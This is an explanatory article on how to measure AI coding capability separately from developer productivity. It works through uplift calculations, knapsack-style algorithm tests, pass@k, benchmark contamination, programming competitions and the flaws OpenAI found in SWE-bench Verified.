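# Measuring AI code generation capability separately from developer productivity

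## What capability and productivity mean when AI writes code

AI code generation is the use of a language model to write computer programs. A language model learns patterns from large amounts of text and code, then produces text in reply to a request. The first widely used tools finished the line a programmer was typing. Current tools take a written request, work through a project's files for minutes or hours, and return a complete change to the code.

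Capability is what an AI system can do by itself on a defined task, under stated conditions of tools, attempts and cost. Productivity is useful output per unit of a developer's time, or of some other input such as money. The effect of AI on productivity is called uplift, the factor by which access to AI multiplies what a person gets done. A developer with an uplift of 1.5 gets 50% more done in a day, and one with an uplift of 0.9 gets 10% less done. Uplift depends partly on capability, but also on how long the task is, how much effort it takes to explain, and how carefully the answer must be checked, all of which differ between workplaces.

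### From model to merged code

A language model alone only produces text. To change software, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. The model and harness together make a coding agent, which works in a loop. For example, the model outputs a command to open a file, and the harness runs the command and returns the contents. The model then outputs an edit, and the harness applies it and runs the program. The loop continues until the model stops or a time or cost limit is reached. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model working together. Anthropic also found that harness design substantially affected results in long coding sessions, so a score that names only the model is incomplete.

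A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Code is usually scored by an automated grader, a program (mostly a set of software tests) that runs the submitted code and marks it as passed or failed. The pass rate is the share of tasks that pass, and it depends on how many attempts are counted and whether one or all of them must succeed. An agent that solves a task in 75% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. All three figures describe the agent fairly, but the 42% matters most to a buyer who needs reliability.

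A software change goes through several steps before it reaches users. A team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store with a full history of changes. Someone files an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a feature. A developer writes the code, saves it in recorded steps called commits, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project. A colleague reviews it and may ask for corrections. If the reviewer is satisfied, the team merges the pull request, and the change becomes part of the code that everyone else builds on. In open-source projects, a maintainer decides whether to merge it.

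### What a benchmark holds fixed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, builds its software tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. The task description and grader are finished before the agent starts, and the agent has no colleagues to consult or persuade. These conditions make comparisons fair, because METR's human contractors get broadly the same instructions as the AI, but they also remove context. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task in its collection is best understood as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who knew the project well might need less time.

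In everyday work, developers have to choose and explain the task, which a benchmark's designers do in advance. Someone then has to wait for the AI's answer, review it, repair it and maintain the result for years. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) labelled screen recordings of programmers at work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, using separate categories for prompting the AI, waiting for its output and reviewing that output.

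Explaining is hard because much of what a project's developers know isn't written down. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) draws on 20 interviews with people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organisations. One interviewee described having to ask a colleague why some code looked the way it did, and added that "the model has no way to ask."

An experiment outside software suggests that models do worse when context is missing. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on office tasks from 44 occupations, then shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The cuts removed hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, so part of its score on the full prompts depended on the work a human expert had put into writing them.

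### A worked example

Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With AI, writing the request and reviewing the result cost 25 minutes. With probability *p* the result is good and the job is finished. Otherwise the developer throws it away and does the task by hand. The expected time in minutes is

25 + (1 − *p*) × 60.

The developer breaks even when this equals 60 minutes, at *p* = 25/60, or about 0.42. If asking and reviewing take 45 minutes instead, perhaps because the code is unfamiliar or the quality standards are high, the break-even value of *p* rises to 45/60, or 0.75.

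| Chance of success, *p* | Expected minutes if asking and reviewing cost 25 | Expected minutes if they cost 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 61 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 43 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 45 |

At *p* = 0.7, the same capability saves 17 minutes in one setting (an uplift of 1.4) and loses 3 in the other (0.95). The developer's speed matters as much. The break-even success rate is the time spent asking and reviewing divided by the time the task takes by hand. If asking and reviewing take 25 minutes, a newcomer who would need two hours by hand gains from any agent that succeeds more than 21% of the time, while an expert who would need half an hour gains only above 83%.

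Patwardhan and colleagues used a formula of this form for their office tasks, which took experts an average of 404 minutes to complete and 109 minutes to review. GPT-4o produced its documents 327 times as fast as the experts, but graders preferred them to the expert's only 12.5% of the time. After accounting for review and redoing, the speedup was 0.87, meaning the work took longer with GPT-4o than without it. GPT-5 was slower, at 90 times expert speed, but it won 39% of comparisons and its speedup after the same adjustment was 1.12. These estimates are biased against the AI because Patwardhan and colleagues treated every document that failed to beat the expert's as worthless, even though graders most often rated GPT-5's losing documents "acceptable but subpar."

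Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculated the GPT-5 figure without that assumption, letting a failed draft add anywhere from no time to the time of a full redo. The speedup then lies between 1.12 and 3.56. Even a model that never fails would reach only the upper end, because the expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing. The speedup on the hour-long coding task is similarly capped at 60/25, or 2.4, in the easier setting and 60/45, or 1.33, in the harder one. Once an agent succeeds nearly every time, the speedup can rise further only if asking and checking take less time.

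The formula also assumes that review catches every fault. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six minutes. The second analyst looks more productive if only time is measured, but someone else has to deal with the errors later. Lijo proposes dividing the time saved per task by the extra defects per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Time saved and errors let through should therefore be reported together, but few of the usual productivity measures include both.

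### Measures of productivity and their weaknesses

Time per task is the most direct measure. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (Paradis, Murillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's researchers timed an engineering task from when a developer starts a separate copy of the code until the new version is tested and built. Time per task falls if developers simply check less. The result also depends on which average the researcher uses. In Lijo's numerical example, a tool that helps more on long tasks lengthens the typical task by 10.5% but cuts total hours by 10.4%, so a report could accurately describe developers as either slower or faster.

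Commits and merged pull requests are popular measures because companies can count them without timing anybody. Becker and colleagues warn that both counts go up when developers split the same work into smaller pieces. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found some sign of smaller pieces in practice. Pull requests from agents changed fewer lines on average than human ones and merged faster, although most of the differences between the two groups were negligible in size. A merge at least records that somebody accepted the change, but that acceptance means less if the reviewer didn't read the change closely. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites research in which more than 80% of pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eventually merged, and adds that agents may be straining the review process. One engineer among the agent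 builders said "people have started to give up" on reading the weekly changes, which had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000.

Lines of code are the weakest of the common measures, because a model can produce wordier code that does the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work on tasks where they could use AI, yet those tasks took longer. At one organisation in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, AI-generated code rose from roughly four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, about 45 times the earlier rate. The interviewee could not put a money value on this output and treated the number as a warning.

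Quality measures are meant to catch problems that output counts miss. They include defects that reach users, service failures, and warnings from static analysis, in which a program scans code for likely faults without running it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) tracked both output and quality in repositories that adopted coding agents. Where agents were the first AI tool, monthly commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%, while static-analysis warnings rose by 18% and code complexity by 35%. Repositories that had already used AI inside the editor showed no clear rise in commits or added lines, but their complexity rose by 43%. Whether the extra commits in the first group were worth the added warnings and complexity depends on how valuable those commits were, which the counts don't measure.

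Quality scores can also rise without any improvement in quality. In *EngThrive*, Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft use the number of completed pull requests per service incident as a main measure of quality. If AI leads developers to split their work into twice as many pull requests, this ratio doubles even if the number of incidents stays the same. Their defence is to read several measures together and to count a gain in speed only if quality and ease of work do not get worse.

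Upkeep is the hardest thing to measure because the problems appear months or years later. The interviews with agent builders describe "comprehension debt", in which teams accept code that works before anyone understands it well enough to modify it safely. One engineer said that when the time came to restructure such code, "you have no way to begin." Common proxies for maintainability are no more reliable than the other counts. In the repositories with earlier AI use, the share of comment lines, which are notes for later readers, rose by 22% alongside the jump in complexity, so a manager looking only at comments would have thought the documentation had improved.

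Developers' views of a tool reflect things that none of these measures cover. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,989 survey responses from engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Of those who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, yet around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was 0.34, so differences in time saved account for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied with savings of half an hour or less.

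Chen and colleagues then interviewed 11 developers and managers to learn what else mattered, and arrived at six factors:

- self-sufficiency, or how rarely a developer has to interrupt a colleague;
- frustration and mental load;
- the rate and quality of task completion;
- ease of peer review;
- growth in technical expertise;
- a sense of ownership of the code.

Some of these conflict with each other. An assistant that saves a junior developer hours of reading error logs raises task completion today, but several interviewees, who had learned to find faults by reading such logs, worried that it also removes that practice. Ownership also has a practical benefit, since a developer who wrote most of a program knows where to look when it fails. The interviews cover one company and an assistant that did much less by itself than current agents do. They are good evidence of what developers count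 as productivity, but they don't show how large any of the effects are.

### Who infers one from the other

Buyers confuse capability with productivity when they choose tools. Houck and colleagues describe engineering leaders who hear that AI makes a coding task 56% faster and expect 50% more shipped products, although writing new code takes up only about 15% of an average developer's day. Product teams have made a similar mistake. Paradis and colleagues found many benchmarks for models but no standard ones for the experience of using products built on them, and they argue that teams therefore focused on model quality at the expense of the developer.

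Forecasters want to know how much AI will speed up research, but their long data series measure capability. One tracks the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR (2026) cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. Turning a horizon into a speedup requires records of how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand. Pass rates do not include this time, which is 25 or 45 minutes in the worked example.

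The distinction between capability and productivity matters for safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable, includes a threshold for AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic added a clearer definition in version 3.1. Evidence for such thresholds can be weak. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI research and judged that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because earlier METR work had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

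## Tests on algorithmic problems such as the knapsack

The simplest tests of capability use small algorithmic problems for which a computer can work out the right answer. A popular one is the knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag with a weight limit can hold. In the 0/1 version, each item is either taken whole or left out. A firm that picks projects under a fixed budget faces the same problem, with costs in place of weights.

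Suppose the bag holds 10 units of weight and there are three items.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 4 |

An obvious shortcut is to start with the item that has the highest value per unit of weight. That item is A, but taking it leaves 4 units of room, too little for B or C, so the bag is worth 30. Taking B and C instead fills the bag exactly and gives 40. A greedy heuristic like this shortcut, which takes the best-looking option at each step and never reverses a choice, is fast and often right.

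Trying every combination always finds the best one, but each extra item doubles the number of combinations, from 8 with three items to almost 17 million with 24. Dynamic programming avoids most of this work by solving smaller versions of the problem first and storing the answers. Let V(*i*, *w*) be the highest value that the first *i* items can give in a bag of capacity *w*, and let item *i* have weight *w*ᵢ and value *v*ᵢ. Either item *i* stays out, or it goes in, adds *v*ᵢ and leaves *w* − *w*ᵢ of capacity for the earlier items:

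V(*i*, *w*) = max( V(*i* − 1, *w*), *v*ᵢ + V(*i* − 1, *w* − *w*ᵢ) ).

With no items the value is 0, and an item heavier than *w* cannot be included. In the example, the maximum value from A and B in a bag of capacity 10 is 30, so V(2, 10) = 30. In a bag of capacity 5 only B fits, so V(2, 5) = 20. Adding C gives V(3, 10) = max(30, 20 + 20) = 40.

The program fills in one number for each pair of item and capacity, so its cost is proportional to items times capacity, or about 30 steps here. That is cheap for a capacity of 10 and hopeless for a capacity of a trillion, because each extra digit in the capacity makes the table ten times as large. Knapsack is one of the NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large instance. (An instance is one concrete set of numbers, such as the three items above.)

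### Three tests with one name

A claim that a model "can solve the knapsack problem" may rest on any of three tests. In the easiest to run, the model receives a list of items and replies with a selection, working in text. To succeed, it must search through many combinations and do long sums without error.

A researcher can also have the model write a solver and run it on many instances. If the request uses the textbook wording, a correct program may show only recall, since the recurrence above appears in many courses and websites. In *Code Generation and Algorithmic Problem Solving Using Llama 3.1 405B*, Deroy and Maity (2024) had a subject expert review such a program from Meta's Llama model. The expert judged it correct, with the usual complexity of items times capacity, and complained mainly about missing comments and avoidable memory use. If the request describes the problem in everyday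 terms, the model must first recognise it as a knapsack problem.

The hardest version is to write a solver that is fast on instances too large for the textbook dynamic-programming table. This takes optimization skill, because the program's author has to choose between exact and approximate methods, exploit the structure of the particular problem, and make sure the program returns a usable answer before time runs out.

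Like other benchmarks, all three tests leave out the work of choosing the task, explaining it and checking the result. To solve a scheduling problem at work, for example, someone first has to recognize that it is an optimization problem and then find the weights and values.

### The same problem in other words

In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) tested how much wording matters by describing identical instances of three NP-hard problems in different ways. The problems were knapsack, graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem. Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two connected points match. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

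Each instance came in a textbook wording and in three everyday "costumes". For knapsack, these were selling a limited stock of lemonade to customers with different offers, filling a stay in Paris with sights, and buying party decorations on a budget. There was also an inverted wording, in which the task is to pick items with *at least* a given total weight and the *lowest* total value. Duchnowski and colleagues set that weight so that the right answer is the set of items the original solution left out, which keeps the difficulty equal. In the worked example, the items weigh 16 in total, so the inverted task is to pick at least 6 units of weight with the lowest total value, and the answer is A.

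The researchers generated 150 random instances of each problem, with 4 to 24 items for knapsack, and counted only optimal answers as correct. The models either answered in text or wrote Python code that passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver. The table gives the knapsack results as percentages, averaged over the three costumes. The models marked "reasoning" generate long chains of thought before they answer and got no worked example in the prompt. For the other models, the text columns show results with one worked example.

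| Model | Text: textbook | Text: costumed | Text: inverted | Code: textbook | Code: costumed | Code: inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 48 | 45 | 89 | 82 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37 | 33 | 11 | 51 | 50 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37 | 35 | 13 | 45 | 38 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 29 | 27 | 28 | 87 | 79 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 63 | 62 | 67 | 98 | 99 | 99 |

Letting the models write code affected accuracy far more than changing the wording did. When Gurobi does the search, a model only has to translate the description into a formal problem, a task that grows in proportion to the length of the text. When answering in text, no model matched the greedy rule from the worked example, which solved 75% of the same instances. Duchnowski and colleagues then built a harder set from instances on which that rule fails. GPT-4o's accuracy in text fell from 50% to 15%, while its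 accuracy with code stayed near 90%. They interpret the drop as a sign that models answering in text mostly follow a greedy strategy. On the harder set, the crude rule of taking the most valuable items first still solved 61% of instances, compared with 49% for DeepSeek-R1 in text.

In the study, wording generally affected performance least on the knapsack problem. When answering in text, GPT-4o coloured 60% of textbook networks optimally but fewer than 1% of inverted ones, while DeepSeek-R1 solved all the textbook colouring problems but only 38% of the inverted ones. When GPT-4o used code, its accuracy on the travelling salesman problem fell from 86% with the textbook wording to 49% when the problem was presented as a different scenario.

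Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that standard models often recite known solutions when they seem to reason. The gaps support that conclusion, but other evidence complicates it. Only about 10% of GPT-4o's wrong answers were right for the original problem, fewer than would be expected if it had simply overlooked the inversion. Most of the gaps remained when the prompt named the underlying problem, so failure to recognise it can't fully explain them either. Some failures had little to do with algorithms. Of 100 failed text answers from DeepSeek-R1 that the researchers read, 93 had hit the length limit before settling on a solution. Of 100 failures with code, 32 came from Python errors such as unclosed brackets.

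In a smaller test, the model had to write the algorithm itself. *Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems* (Catir, Claesson and Tsoupidi, 2025) described a person moving house who wants to use as few boxes as possible, all with the same weight limit. This is the bin-packing problem, a relative of knapsack. GitHub Copilot's program packed the items in order, opened a new box whenever the next item did not fit, and never went back to earlier boxes. With a limit of 10 and items of 6, 5, 4 and 5, this method uses three boxes, although two are enough (6 with 4, and 5 with 5).

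Copilot's program gave the right number of boxes on 754 of 1,000 random instances. Catir and colleagues count a problem as solved only if every instance is right, so Copilot failed. A user who tried two or three small examples could easily have accepted the program. The figure of 754 depends on how they drew the random items, and the program could do much worse on a removal firm's awkward furniture. When they explicitly asked for an exact algorithm, Copilot gave them another heuristic.

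All these results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models. Interpreting any newer score still requires knowing whether the model answered in text or wrote code.

### Solvers for large instances

*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 optimization problems, including two harder variants of knapsack, with up to 11,000 variables. Each generated program had 10 seconds per instance on a single processor core, too little to find the exact optimum in most cases. The score is the ratio between the program's result and the best known one, so matching the best known result scores 1. A crash, a timeout or a broken constraint scores 0. For comparison, the researchers spent about half an hour per problem choosing and tuning a conventional solver, and these solvers averaged 0.797.

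The best model that wrote its program in one go, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.651. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its medium setting, scored 0.571 in one go and 0.842 inside FunSearch, a harness that generates programs, tests them on practice instances and builds on the best, here for 64 rounds. The harness therefore moved o3-mini from well behind the conventional solvers to ahead of them. Reliability improved less, and no agent produced valid answers on every instance for more than 56% of the problems, compared with 61% for the conventional solvers. Because tuning was limited to half an hour, the comparison is with a competent specialist working quickly, which is realistic for some workplaces but too easy a standard for others.

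The models tested in CO-Bench are also old, but *FrontierOR* (2026) gives a more current picture. It has 180 problems drawn from research papers on routing, scheduling, packing and similar subjects, with instances of up to ten million variables and constraints. A model writes one program per problem, which may call Gurobi, and gets a few chances to fix crashes. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best result in the latest evaluation. On 39% of the large instances, its programs came within 1% of Gurobi's result, or beat it, in no more time than Gurobi took.

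This standard is strict because a program that finds an equally good answer slightly more slowly counts as a failure, so the other 61% includes some useful programs. Gurobi is also a harder baseline to beat than the greedy rules in the knapsack study, although it leaves room for improvement, since it fails to reach the optimum within an hour on 46% of the large instances. *FrontierOR* reports that most generated programs ran without crashing, but that they broke constraints or gave poor answers more often as instances grew, so a team that tested such a program only on small instances would overrate it.

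The one-program rule probably matters a good deal, given how much 64 rounds of testing helped o3-mini. Wang and colleagues have set up a competition, due to start in January 2027, in which teams build agents that test and improve their solvers before the organisers run the solvers on hidden instances. Solvers in the main track may use only open-source software, so their scores won't be directly comparable with the 39%.

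The competition will score programs by a ratio much like CO-Bench's, and the organisers acknowledge a weakness in it. Suppose a delivery plan has a fixed cost of 1,000, to which the best known routes add 10 and a program's routes add 20. The program scores 1,010/1,020, or 0.99, although its routes cost twice as much. An average near 1 can therefore hide large differences in the part of the problem the program controls.

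### HumanEval and the counting of attempts

Most early scores for code generation came from simpler problems. HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, has 164 hand-written problems. Each gives the name and inputs of a short Python function and a description of what it should do, and hidden tests check the model's version. Typical tasks are about as hard as sorting or reversing a list. Despite its similar name, RealHumanEval is an experiment with human programmers.

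When a score allows several attempts, the usual measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. A researcher could make exactly *k* attempts per problem and see whether any succeeds, but that gives a noisy answer. It is better to make a larger number *n*, count the *c* that pass, and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 attempts, and 21 of them use only failures. Pass@5 is then 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For *k* = 1 the formula gives 3/10, the plain success rate. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

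Treating 30% as the true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83, produces estimates that are too low on average. The observed rate is sometimes above the true one and sometimes below, and because the curve (1 − *p*)ᵏ bends upwards, the errors do not cancel. The formula with C avoids this bias because it averages over every group of 5 from the 10 attempts, and each group is as good a sample as 5 fresh attempts.

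*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 456 problems from leading programming competitions. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 35.5% at the first attempt and 46.6% within four. If it had had the same 35.5% chance on every problem at each attempt, it would have solved about 83% within four. The extra attempts helped less than that because the model must have been nearly certain to solve some problems and nearly certain to fail on many others.

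Pass@*k* also relies on a way to identify the successful attempt. In a benchmark, the hidden tests do this automatically, but a developer with four candidate programs and no such tests has to read all four.

### Contamination and dated problems

HumanEval is saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the ceiling to distinguish strong models. Wang and colleagues note in presenting AetherCode that by 2025 the best models solved more than 90% of its problems. Some of the rise may reflect contamination rather than skill. Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, which allows the model to pass by reproducing an answer. HumanEval's problems have been public since 2021, and training data includes much of the public web.

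LiveCodeBench uses dates to address contamination. Its maintainers keep collecting new problems from competition websites such as LeetCode and AtCoder and record when each appeared, so researchers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. This requires an honest cut-off date from the model's developer, and each set of problems stops being useful for newer models that have trained on it. Filtering by date also misses new problems that closely resemble old ones. Dates don't help with the knapsack problem, because its standard solutions are in textbooks. Testing more than recall requires putting the problem in an unfamiliar scenario or using larger instances.

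AetherCode's results by year suggest contamination but don't prove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 33.7% of the problems from 2024 and 25.0% of those from 2025. Qwen3-235B-A22B fell from 19.1% to 7.1%, while o4-mini-high fell only from 35.8% to 32.6%. The 2025 set had only 56 problems, and they may have been harder.

Dated problems also don't prevent models from being over-prepared for one programming language. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) converted LiveCodeBench's Python tasks to 11 other languages and averaged ten runs per model to reduce noise. On problems from February to May 2025, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64.4% in Python, 44.2% in C++ and 2.8% in Rust, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed between 70% and 73% in all three. A buyer comparing only the Python scores would have thought the two models fairly close.

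Weak tests inflate scores as well. For AetherCode, Wang and colleagues gathered more than 30,000 human solutions known to be right or wrong. Automatically generated tests rejected only 89.9% of the wrong ones. The team then hired 67 experienced competitive programmers to write more tests until every wrong solution in the collection failed. They argue that LiveCodeBench and other benchmarks with cruder tests overstate what models can do.

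### Competition programming in 2026

AetherCode's conclusion, based on 2025 models, that a significant gap separates models from the best human competitors is now out of date. Live contests are the best evidence of this, because their new problems rule out contamination and the human opponents are at full strength. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for school students, OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025. OpenAI's system also solved all 12 problems in the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Both results appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

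The 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals were more lopsided. In the algorithm division, where solutions must be exact, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. It needed about three hours for one problem and longer for another. The heuristic division is closer to CO-Bench, since contestants seek the best result on an open-ended task. A human, Przemysław Dębiak, had narrowly won it in 2025. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won this division too, although the organisers had chosen a problem to favour people. Dębiak guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In an earlier AtCoder optimization contest, an agent from Sakana AI beat 804 human participants using $1,300 of computing.

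The best-documented win came in August 2026, when a system from the chip maker NVIDIA, run during the IOI before the problems were public, scored 535.4 out of 600 (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). The top contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (also reported in People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). The run was unofficial and unsupervised, but the system had the same time limit, internet restrictions and submission limit as the contestants.

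The AI system did not have the human contestants' limits on computing. Ficek and colleagues describe the method in detail for the previous year's problems. The model writes up to 200 programs per problem, the harness submits 10 that differ from each other, and the judge's scores guide the next round, for five rounds in total. The general version of the larger NVIDIA model scored 304 points with a single attempt per problem and 502 with all five rounds, well above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Repeated attempts scored by an official judge added nearly 200 points, and developers have no such judge for a new feature.

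These victories contrast with the 39% on FrontierOR, but the tests differ in almost every condition. The contest systems spent hours on a handful of problems, learned from feedback, and had to beat people working under a time limit. Claude Fable 5 wrote one program for each of 180 problems, and those programs had to keep up with a commercial solver. Neither result measures a general "algorithmic ability" that would carry over to the other test.

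The contests are also a narrow sample of programming. Dębiak described AtCoder's on-site algorithm problems as extremely heavy on thinking but relatively easy to implement. By contrast, fixing a bug in a large, established project can take hours of reading other people's code, even when the fix is only three simple lines.

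## Tests on real software issues, graded automatically

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair existing software. Its tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. In each task, the model tries to fix a problem that a human developer has already fixed, and the result is graded by running the project's own tests.

One task, number 11099, comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The issue was that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Django checked each username against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches both the end of a text and the spot just before a final line break. The developer who fixed the bug replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. The change took two lines in one file.

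The benchmark turns this repair into a task by restoring Django's code to its state before the fix. The agent gets the old code and the text of the issue, but not the developer's solution or the tests that came with it. It explores the project, edits files and submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests.

Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. For the username bug, such a test would submit a username ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass on the new code. One of these might check that Django still accepts an ordinary username, since otherwise an agent could pass by rejecting every username. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one other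 function scores zero.

### From 90,000 pull requests to 500 tasks

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the new tests with and without the fix, and kept only the candidates in which the fix made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. This method takes less work than writing tasks from scratch because other people have already written the issue, the solution and the tests. Its weakness is that those people wrote the tests to check one particular solution rather than to grade other solutions.

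The average project had about 438,000 lines of code, and the average fix changed 33 of them. In the first experiments, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its patch in one go, with no agent loop. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Some tasks were unfair to any solver, so in 2024 OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, and three people judged each task independently. The 500 tasks kept after the review make up SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies soon quoted scores on it in almost every model launch. By June 2026, the best score in a table R&D World (2026) compiled was 95.5%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.

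### What SWE-bench Verified contains

The Django username bug is fairly typical. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes. The reviewers who built the set estimated that an engineer familiar with the project would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They estimated more than four hours for only three tasks.

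Those estimates may be too low. METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and the engineers may not have known the projects well.

The tasks also come from few projects. Django alone supplies nearly half of them, and five projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain attribute the small size of the tasks to the selection method. Pull requests that come with their own tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs, and the human reviewers then removed issues with an unclear scope. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small to medium issues in Python projects by itself, which is a useful skill but a small part of software engineering.

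The harness affected scores about as much as the model did. Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different harness. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, scores improved so much that the chart in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now leaves out the earlier results by default.

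### OpenAI's case for abandoning it

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons.

The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full 500. The true share could be somewhat higher, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Brand and Denain had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%, after checking 40 tasks that the top five agents had all failed. OpenAI examined more tasks with more reviewers, so its figure deserves more weight.

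The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that pass only if the solution is written in one particular way. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for diagrams that show the type of each variable. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function still fails, because the import error stops the tests from running.

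In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the issue didn't describe. For example, a developer working on SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues in one function in a single pull request. The tests cover all three, although the task description mentions only one. OpenAI saw models fix the described issue correctly and fail on the other two.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task, trying different prompts across 15 turns. All three reproduced fixes or task details from memory. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number of the Django username task, wrote out both changed lines with their correct line numbers. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed them. OpenAI shows only a few cases and gives no rate, so they establish that contamination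 exists but not how much it raised any model's score.

Contamination can also help a model pass a faulty test. In another Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and the model solved the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

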